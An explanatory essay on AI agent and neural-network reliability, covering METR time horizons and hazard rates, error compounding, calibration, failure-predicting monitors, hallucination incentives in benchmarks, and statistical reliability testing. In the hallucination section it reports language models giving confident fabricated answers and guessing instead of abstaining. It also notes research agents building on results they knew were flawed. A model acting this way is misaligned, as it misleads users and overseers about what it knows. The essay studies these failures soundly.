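A long task gives an agent many chances to fail. METR summarises an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, however far it has got. Specialists in survival analysis call this a constant hazard, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way. If $T$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

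$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T}$$

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. We would expect this if a task were a chain of small pieces, each piece could fail independently of the others, and one failure ruined the whole task.

Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives $t = 0.322\,T$, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15, which Ord considered close enough for such noisy data. The formula predicts a 99% horizon of 51 seconds for the same model.

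People's results did not fit a constant hazard. The people METR tested completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so under a constant hazard they would have completed one in 256 tasks of that length, or 0.4%. They completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the results may combine people of different ability.

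In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard for AI agents too. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, which we can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

With $k = 1$, this is the old formula. With $k$ below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. The estimates of $k$ for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and every one was reliably below 1. For people, $k$ was about 0.37. With $k = 0.6$, an agent would complete 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, instead of the 25% expected with a constant hazard. But its 80% horizon would be only 0.15 times its 50% horizon, instead of 0.32 times, so it would be less dependable on short tasks than a constant hazard implies.

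Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit the pattern neatly, with a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A lower $k$ would have explained this, but its estimated $k$ was close to that of other models, and Ord said he was puzzled. METR's own curve, which uses a different formula, fits the data slightly better than the one with $k$. Their estimates of the length of task that agents can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20, so neither curve gives a trustworthy figure for people who need that reliability.

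### When mixed tasks look like falling risk

The falling hazard may only be apparent, because METR's tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but half the tasks of each length are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 160 minutes. Averaging the two success curves gives a 50% horizon of about 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 7 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.22, whereas it would be 0.32 if all tasks had the same constant hazard. Nearly all the long tasks this agent completes are easy ones, on which its success rate falls slowly with length, so the combined curve makes its hazard appear to fall as it works.

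Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao worked out when it applies. If a curve of METR's kind has an 80% horizon no more than a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, constant hazards on tasks of mixed difficulty could have produced the whole curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% and 50% horizons, 15 and 59 minutes, are almost exactly at that limit. The same curve could even be consistent with a hazard that rises during each task.

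Repeated runs can help to separate these explanations. If the hazard is constant, passing a 30-minute task twice is as likely as passing a 60-minute task of the same kind once, because both probabilities equal the square of the chance of passing the 30-minute task once. This equality holds at every level of difficulty, so it also holds on average across a mixture of hard and easy tasks. If the hazard falls during a task, the second half hour is safer than the first, so one success on a 60-minute task should be more common than two successes on a 30-minute one. If the hazard rises, it should be less common.

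Zhao made this comparison with METR's published runs and found no model whose hazard clearly fell. The hazard appeared to rise for the five most capable models in METR's original data. The evidence was weaker in the later data, where Zhao could compare runs started at different times for only five of the most capable models. The hazard appeared to rise for three of those five, but it did not clearly rise for any when Zhao used only the tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

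The comparison assumes that the mixture of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length, and that a 60-minute task behaves like a 30-minute task that continues for another half hour. METR's data can't test these assumptions, and Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to doubt them. In their analysis, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. An apparent rise in the hazard might therefore mean only that longer tasks contain harder work. To find out what happens within a task, researchers need to watch an agent carry out the same task at different lengths.

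### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, with a task so simple that only its length could make it hard. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models didn't have to plan or remember facts from training.

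If every step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and nothing gets corrected, a model completes $n$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^n$. It has an even chance of completing about $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ steps without a mistake. This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy can make a model useful for much longer tasks.

In the experiment, accuracy did not stay constant. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, yet even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 95% per turn would have given it nearly an even chance. Accuracy fell even though Sinha and colleagues did not count an old mistake in the total against later turns. They scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total.

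The length of the conversation may have been enough to cause this decline, or the models' own earlier mistakes might have added to it. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no mistakes in the history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more mistakes, and larger models were no less affected. They attribute this to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

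The researchers changed only the earlier mistakes and saw later ones increase, which is direct evidence that failures at different steps can depend on each other. This evidence applies to models that answer at once. Models that write out their reasoning first were not affected by mistakes in the history, and they could handle far more steps in a single turn (over 2,100 for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet). Most current agents use these reasoning models, so they may largely avoid the effect on simple sums. In research tasks, where mistakes are harder to recognise and undo, the agents that Fei and colleagues studied often built on flawed results even after noticing the flaw.

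Developers can limit the damage by checking the work at intervals. Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. It completes the task without a mistake 37% of the time. If a perfect checker examines the work after every ten steps and lets the agent repeat a faulty block once, the success rate rises to 91%. But the 91% figure holds only if the second attempt at a block is independent of the first. If the agent failed because the block was hard for it, it will probably fail again, and if it makes the same mistake every time, the success rate stays at 37%.

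## Does a network's confidence warn of its failures?

A network's confidence is low on some of the inputs it gets wrong and high on others. If it were low on all of them, an agent could use it to avoid building on a faulty step. For example, if a traffic-sign classifier gave 99% confidence to every sign it read correctly and 50% to every sign it misread, a car could slow down whenever confidence was low, and the misread signs would do little harm. Many users assume that networks work roughly like this. Many researchers have assumed nearly the opposite, that networks give wrong answers with high confidence whenever the input is unfamiliar.

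### Calibration

A network is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the statistician Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. On days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. A weaker requirement is that the average forecast matches the overall share of rainy days. A forecaster could meet this even while giving too high a chance on dry days and too low a chance on wet ones.

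The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort a network's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is the average confidence of all answers in the bin. As an invented example, suppose a sign classifier reads 1,000 signs and gets 910 right.

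| Confidence | Signs | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 800 | 99% | 776 (97%) | 2 points |
| 60% to 90% | 150 | 80% | 105 (70%) | 10 points |
| Below 60% | 50 | 50% | 29 (58%) | 8 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 8 = 3.5 percentage points. Comparing overall average confidence (93.7%) with accuracy (91%) gives a gap of only 2.7 points, because the classifier is underconfident in the last bin, which partly cancels its overconfidence in the others.

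### A calibrated network that flags nothing

A safeguard depends more on whether failures get lower confidence than successes. A car that slowed down whenever the classifier's confidence was 90% or less would slow down for 200 of the 1,000 signs, including 66 of the 90 misread ones. It would pass the other 24 misread signs, more than a quarter of the failures, at normal speed.

A network can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to separate correct answers from wrong ones. If it gives 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time, its expected calibration error is zero, but no confidence threshold will pick out its mistakes. Conversely, a network that gives 55% to every correct answer and 52% to every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 53% would separate them perfectly.

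Researchers often measure this ability by the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. This chance is 0.5 for the network that always gives 90% and 1 for the one that gives 55% or 52%. For the sign classifier it is about 0.80, if we treat all the signs in a bin as tied.

### Overconfident image networks

The belief that networks are overconfident comes in large part from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which reported that the image networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. Larger networks tended to be worse. The paper traced the decline to changes in network design and training, but did not explain why those changes made calibration worse while improving accuracy.

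It also found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, often worked best. Developers divide all of a network's scores by one number, the temperature, before the final step turns them into shares. They choose the temperature using labelled pictures held out of training. If two classes have scores of 4 and 1, the final step gives the first class 95%. With a temperature of 2, the scores become 2 and 0.5, and the first class gets 82%.

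Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number. The largest score stays the largest, so the labels and the accuracy don't change. With only two classes, the order of the pictures by confidence doesn't change either, so temperature scaling can correct an exaggerated confidence of 95% but can't make it easier to tell failures from successes.

Four years later, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some of the newest image models were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions (small filters applied across the whole image). The overconfidence found in 2017 therefore applies to the networks of that time, not to all deep networks.

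### What happens on unfamiliar inputs?

Good calibration on a test set doesn't guarantee good calibration after a distribution shift. The usual fear is that a network's outputs become erratic on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that they often drift towards one constant answer instead. This is the answer that would give the lowest average loss if the network had to produce the same output for every input:

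$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ are the labels of the $N$ training examples and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. For an ordinary classifier, the constant answer is the share of each class in the training data. A network trained on ten equally common classes would drift towards a probability of 10% for each, so low confidence would signal an unfamiliar input.

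Kang and colleagues tested this on seven sets of images and one of product reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included degraded photographs, sketches of ImageNet objects and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure how unfamiliar a set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant. This held for several network designs and three kinds of loss.

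These results are averages over whole sets of inputs, so a network could still confidently mislabel an individual sketch. Of the unfamiliar product reviews, the researchers kept only those the network had misclassified. That may have exaggerated the drift, since networks are often less confident when they are wrong.

Kang and colleagues propose an explanation for the constant answer, based on how layers work. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants called biases. Training adjusts the weights to the combinations of features in the training data. An unfamiliar input produces combinations that fit the weights less well, so the products are smaller, and they shrink further from layer to layer. Near the output, the biases largely determine the answer. When the researchers calculated what a network would output if only the biases remained at a late layer, the result was close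 to the constant answer.

For example, a classifier might sort signs into 17 kinds, with biases that favour none of them. If a clear photograph adds 6 to the score for "stop" and nothing to the other scores, "stop" gets 96%. If an unfamiliar picture adds only 0.3, "stop" gets 8%, not much more than the 6% each class would get from an even split.

### Where the drift fails

Adversarial examples were an exception. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits with the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, the network's outputs were further from the constant than for ordinary digits, and the numbers inside the network were larger in every layer. The attack may work by producing features that fit the weights unusually well, which would defeat the mechanism that lowers confidence on other unfamiliar inputs.

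The other exception arose without an attacker, in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its estimates drifted towards the constant when the pictures were blurred, but away from it when they had specks of noise. The noisier the face, the higher the estimated age. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, though they are not sure why blur and noise had opposite effects.

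Even when the drift occurs, the constant answer may be confident. If 95% of the training scans were healthy, the constant answer is "healthy" with 95% confidence. A scan from an unfamiliar machine could then get a reassuring result because the network extracted so little from it.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) describes a different pattern in a simpler type of network. Far from the training data, the network's outputs approach a straight line in every direction. If two classes' scores rise at different rates along such a line, the gap between them keeps growing and confidence approaches 100%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Kang and colleagues. A photograph's pixel values have a fixed range, so a photograph can't move indefinitely far in any direction, as a measurement like a bank balance can.

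### Training a network to abstain

Developers can use the drift by choosing a training task whose constant answer is a safe action. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible choice, with 1 point for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On CIFAR-10, any given class is right for one picture in ten, so always choosing it earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, while always abstaining earns 0. A network that drifts towards these averages will abstain more often as its inputs become less familiar.

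This happened on the four datasets they used. An ordinary classifier that always chose its most likely class got about as much reward as the reward network on familiar pictures but fell increasingly far behind on unfamiliar ones. It was a weak comparison, though, because it almost never abstained. With these rewards, answering is better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 80%, so an ordinary classifier could also abstain when its confidence is below 80%. The researchers included such a classifier as an upper limit on what was achievable, and the reward network came fairly close to it. But they had calibrated that classifier on the unfamiliar pictures, which developers usually don't have in advance.

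### Programs that predict failure in use

A network's inner layers may contain warning signs that its final confidence doesn't show. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compares three programs that look for these signs.

SelfChecker records what each layer's output typically looks like for each class. For a new input, it finds the class that each layer's output fits best, and raises an alarm if that class differs from the network's final answer for most of a selected group of layers. DeepInfer calculates backwards from the required output to the conditions an input should meet, then counts how many of them the input violates. Prophecy learns rules from the network's internal activity on inputs that the network got right and wrong.

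Pinconschi and colleagues first tried to repeat the published results. They succeeded with SelfChecker on the one network its developers had supplied, which classified CIFAR-10 pictures. SelfChecker raised an alarm on 1,251 of the network's 1,955 mistakes (64%) and on 239 of its 8,045 correct answers (3%). DeepInfer had 29 small networks for tabular data. Its results matched the published ones for the networks on diabetes and house prices, but not for those on bank marketing and credit. The supplied code differed between networks, and some values came from precomputed files.

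Comparing the programs was even harder. The original DeepInfer could not process images and SelfChecker crashed on tables, so the researchers had to modify both. The developers also used terms differently. SelfChecker's developers used "true positive" to mean a mistake that the program caught, whereas the usual convention counts correct predictions as positive. DeepInfer's published figures were inconsistent on this point.

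The researchers therefore scored all three with a correlation that stays the same if the two categories are swapped. It is 1 for perfect warnings and 0 for warnings no better than chance. On tabular data, DeepInfer averaged 0.41, SelfChecker 0.33 and Prophecy 0.31. On CIFAR-10, SelfChecker scored 0.68 and DeepInfer about 0.62. Prophecy scored only 0.06, but this rose to 0.50 when its training data contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

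The averages hide cases where a monitor was useless. DeepInfer raised no alarms for three of the networks, and SelfChecker raised one for every input to another. The ranking is also doubtful. All three programs monitored the same CIFAR-10 network, so each should have had the same number of mistakes to catch, about 1,955. The published counts add up to 1,860 mistakes for Prophecy and 4,401 for DeepInfer. A different split of the data might explain Prophecy's total but is unlikely to explain DeepInfer's.

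A monitor that works well on an inaccurate network may be impractical on an accurate one. On the CIFAR-10 network, which got a fifth of the pictures wrong, 84% of SelfChecker's alarms were real. Suppose it still caught 64% of mistakes and wrongly flagged 3% of correct answers on a network that was wrong once in 1,000 answers. In 100,000 answers, it would catch 64 of the 100 mistakes and raise about 3,000 false alarms. Only one alarm in about 48 would be real, and a driver would soon ignore them. Pinconschi and colleagues say that such monitors mainly suit inputs that resemble the training data, so they may also fail after a distribution shift.

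### Why language models guess

A language model can express doubt in words or decline to answer, but it often does neither. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues trace language models' fabrications to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern will reveal a birthday that the text doesn't mention. They estimate how often this happens using Alan Turing's method, which takes the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample as an estimate of how likely the next observation is to be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should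 get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. *PhantomBench* (2026) likewise describes fabrication as concentrated on rare concepts, and finds that models behave similarly when asked about concepts that don't exist.

Good calibration doesn't prevent these errors. A model could correctly give each date a probability of about 1 in 365 and still print one, and the reader would see a definite date. OpenAI's published figures for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for preferred answers.

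The second stage should teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is better however small $p$ is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing falsehoods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that many developers train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and that people often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

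The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad p > t$$

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.6 points under ordinary scoring, but loses an average of 0.6 points with this penalty.

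### Do models abstain when mistakes are costly?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They told each model how much credit it would get for abstaining, an amount equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a mistake.

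The models abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by never answering. At a penalty of 9, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 90% of each model's attempted answers were right. At a penalty of 3, fewer than 75% were.

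They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both mistakes and accuracy, so a developer seeking a higher leaderboard rank would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.) Like other methods that rely on repeated runs, the safeguard catches only mistakes that vary between attempts.

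This experiment shows that a scoring rule can change which methods look worth adopting, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmarks, since nobody trained a model under the new rule. The four models are also no longer the newest. Still, the incentive to guess is real and affects how we should read accuracy figures. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer mistakes.

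### When confidence can serve as a safeguard

Confidence can be a useful safeguard when developers have checked it on inputs like those the network will receive, and when there is a safe response to a doubtful answer, such as slowing the car or ordering another medical test. The most relevant figure is the error rate among answers that people or machines will act on without further checks. For the invented sign classifier, 24 (3%) of the 800 answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong. The carmaker could not have learned this rate from an expected calibration error of 3.5 points.

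Testers have to measure that 3% again for each important condition. Suppose, as before, that the classifier misreads 60 of 200 snowy signs. If 54 of those mistakes come with low confidence, the car will slow down for most of them, and the main effect of snow is delay. If only six do, the threshold gives almost no protection in snow, even though it works well on clear days.

Confidence protects much less against an attacker, who can search for a perturbation that produces a wrong label with high confidence. It is also unreliable when the network has learned a misleading pattern, as with the noise that apparently passed for wrinkles, because the pattern can make the network confident in a wrong answer. A car needs a separate check against these failures, such as the map of known stop signs.

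## How much testing shows that a network is reliable, and what must be assumed?

However a carmaker combines a sign classifier, a confidence threshold and a map of known stop signs, it still has to show that the combination rarely fails. Engineers usually express this as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails on one input from actual use. The word "demand" comes from equipment such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant, which does nothing until something calls on it. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, apply the measure to networks:

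$$\mathrm{pfd} = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{\text{the network is wrong on } x\}\cdot Op(x)$$

$Op(x)$ is the operational profile, the probability that $x$ is the next input in actual use. The other factor is 1 if the network gets $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so a mistake on a common input adds more to the sum than a mistake on a rare one. Testers can't check every possible photograph, so they have to estimate the sum from a sample.

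### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each test, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is only 5%, a run of $n$ successes is good evidence that the true probability of failure is below $p$. For a confidence level $C$, setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to $1-C$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

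| Claimed limit on failures | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one in $N$ takes about $3N$ tests without a failure. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of one in $N$ or higher would pass at most one time in twenty, not that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the claim.

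A classifier that is only slightly better than the limit of 1 failure in 1,000 will probably fail the test too. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A manufacturer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a classifier about ten times better than the limit.

A single failure doesn't rule out the claim. About 4,740 tests with no more than one failure support a limit of 1 in 1,000. But developers will usually want to repair the fault, and Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that the count must then start again because the repaired program is a different one. This is a particular problem for networks, since retraining to correct one mistake can change every weight.

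The calculation depends on four assumptions. The test inputs must come from actual use, in the right proportions. The tests must be independent. Each test must be scored correctly, which a faulty answer key can prevent. And the system must stay the same during and after testing.

### Thirty thousand frames, three hundred signs

Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest measuring an algorithm's use by how many times it runs instead of by elapsed time. For a sign classifier, every video frame would then count as one test. But a car films the same sign many times as it approaches, and a classifier that misreads the sign in one frame will probably misread it in the next.

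Suppose a carmaker tests its classifier on 30,000 frames without a failure, which seems enough for a claim of 1 in 10,000. The frames come from clips of 100, one clip per sign, and the correlation between failures on two frames of the same clip is $\rho = 0.5$. Statisticians estimate how many independent tests such a sample is worth by dividing its size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of frames in a clip:

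$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{30{,}000}{1 + 99 \times 0.5} \approx 594$$

With 594 failure-free tests, the carmaker can claim a limit of about 1 in 200. This estimate is rough because the formula was designed for averages, not for runs without failure. The carmaker also cannot measure the correlation from the test, because there were no failures to compare, so it has to take the value of 0.5 from another source.

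Dependence between successive tests can matter even when failures are rare. Suppose the classifier misreads one sign in 1,000, and misreads that sign in every frame. It then has a 74% chance of passing all 300 sign clips. If its failures were independent across the 30,000 frames, it would have almost no chance. Zhao and colleagues mention a belief that dependence hardly matters when failures are rare, though they add that it needs further study. The belief is more plausible for the shutdown system of a nuclear plant, where long intervals separate the demands.

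The carmaker could film 30,000 different signs and count each sign as one test. That would remove most of the dependence between tests, but if the network misread one sign filmed on a snowy afternoon, it would still be more likely to misread the others filmed that afternoon.

### A different mix of inputs

A failure rate also changes when the operational profile changes, even if the network stays the same. Suppose a network classifies three kinds of sign and has a fixed failure rate on each. The table compares two regions with different proportions of the three kinds.

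| Signs | Failure rate | Share in region A | Adds to total | Share in region B | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1% | 70% | 0.07% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Worn | 1% | 25% | 0.25% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Partly hidden | 20% | 5% | 1.00% | 20% | 4.00% |
| All signs | | | 1.3% | | 4.4% |

The total more than triples. A carmaker that knows the three separate rates can calculate the new total without repeating the test, if partly hidden signs are no harder in region B than in region A. It should measure the rate for partly hidden signs most carefully, because they account for three-quarters of the failures even in region A.

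*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) argues that test sets rarely match the operational profile. People who build a test set usually choose the classes, decide how many pictures each should have, and fill these quotas from search engines or with their own cameras, so the set over-represents whatever is easy to find. But a hospital that tests a network on every X-ray it took in a year has something close to a random sample of its own work. To apply the test result to a neighbouring hospital, it has to assume that both take the same kinds of X-ray.

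Even a small bias can waste most of a large sample. If $n$ pictures come from a population of $N$, the average squared error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = E[\rho^2]\cdot\frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of right and wrong answers in the population. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between a picture's being in the sample and the network's getting it right. For a sample of half the population and a typical $\rho$ of 0.1, the formula gives $0.01\,\sigma^2$. A random sample of just 100 pictures would be equally accurate. Goldman and Tsotsos also cite a survey of 250,000 people that was worth no more than a random sample of ten.

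They also argue that keeping the error within five percentage points would require at least half of all possible images. This doesn't follow, because they hold the correlation at 0.1 for samples of any size. By their own upper bound, the correlation could be no larger than about 0.000003 for a sample of a billion images out of $10^{20}$. Their broader point still holds, because collecting more images from a biased source doesn't remove the bias. A million photographs with region A's mix of signs would give a very precise estimate that 1.3% of signs are misread, but cars in region B would still misread 4.4%.

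Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a network reaches its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy. This might reveal, for example, that the network recognises ships by the water around them. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show how often the network fails.

### Can a program that always repeats its mistakes have a failure rate?

Some engineers reject failure rates for software altogether because a program that gets an input wrong will get it wrong every time, whereas a bearing wears out at an unpredictable moment. If nothing about the program is random, it is unclear what a probability of failure refers to.

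Daniels and Tudor report a reply from Ladkin and Littlewood, who defend failure rates. Ladkin and Littlewood agree that a program that has failed once will fail again whenever exactly the same circumstances recur. They note that nobody knows when the program will next receive an input that makes it fail, so the uncertainty is about the inputs. For example, a sign classifier with fixed weights may misread a particular rusty sign every time, but the driver still can't tell whether the next sign will be like it.

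Daniels and Tudor object that the usual calculation also requires the chance of success to be the same on every run. In one of their examples, a program has a counter that can go no higher than 65,535, so it works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. They also object to treating a million copies that each run for an hour as equivalent to one copy that runs for a million hours, since the short runs can't reveal a fault that takes two hours to develop.

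The problem with the counter arises from memory, which an image classifier that handles one photograph at a time doesn't have. Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant chance of success may be a fair assumption for some simple safety programs that, like this classifier, have no memory. Other parts of the car may have memory, since some commercial systems store signs they have already detected. A language model's output in a long conversation also depends on what came before, including the model's own mistakes.

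The leap-year example applies to image classifiers too. A carmaker that tests from April to October may never test on a snow-covered sign, so thousands of successful hours would be very little evidence of how the classifier performs in January. Ladkin and Littlewood are right that a program can have a failure rate even though it makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input. But the rate depends on the conditions of use as well as the program, so it means little unless those conditions are reported with it.

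Daniels and Tudor prefer formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its written requirements. Tudor's company, D-RisQ, sells a tool for this, and the paper reports a trial in which the tool did well. Formal methods work when somebody can write the requirement precisely. Nobody has precisely defined which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, so a proof about an image classifier can cover only narrower properties, such as whether the label stays the same under every perturbation below a certain size.

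### Dividing the inputs into cells

An ordinary test checks one photograph and ignores everything near it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, try to learn more from each labelled example by also testing the region around it. They divide the space of inputs into small cells, estimate how often the network fails in each cell, and weight the results by how often each cell occurs in use:

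$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here $Op_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. If a cell receives one input in 10,000 and the network gets 2% of those wrong, the cell adds 0.0002% to the total.

Their main example is a set of points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes, which might represent red and green traffic lights. They first found the smallest distance between two points of different classes, which was 0.004013 in a square with sides of length 1. They then made the cells slightly smaller than this, 0.004 on each side, so that each should contain only one class. This gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

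Next, they estimated the operational profile by placing a smooth bump over each data point and adding up the bumps. The height of the sum at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the probability of that cell. They then needed the true class for each cell. If the cell contained labelled points of one class, they used that class. If it contained points of both classes, they assumed the network always failed there. If it was empty, they had the network label random points in the cell and took the majority label as the true class. Finally, they tested the network on random points in each cell, counted the mistakes and calculated the weighted sum.

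| Data | Test error | Average failure rate of the cells | Failure rate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the main example, weighting raised the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because the network made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where many of the inputs fell. Both figures are far below the test error of 1.80%. If the test points are a random sample of actual use, the test error and the weighted rate estimate the same quantity and shouldn't differ by a factor of almost four. Zhao and colleagues, however, take the difference as a sign that the network is robust.

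The empty cells may explain part of the gap. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote records its wrong answer as the true class, so the cell appears to have no failures. The gap was largest for the sparse data, which probably left the most cells empty. The bumps could also have spread some weight away from the boundary, where the mistakes are.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the network beats random guessing in every cell, and they warn that the assumption fails if there are "really bad failure regions". People would then have to label the inputs there. The method can therefore detect mistakes scattered among correct answers, but it can miss a solid block of mistakes where there is no labelled data. This is a serious limitation because errors can fill large connected regions.

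The method also treats errors in the estimates for different cells as independent, so they mostly cancel out and the result looks very precise. For the main example, the published upper limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. But the published variance of 0.000004 would give an upper limit of about 0.88% by the paper's own formula, so the column of variances may contain standard deviations instead. Both limits are well below the test error, so neither seems to cover the uncertainty that comes from the assumptions.

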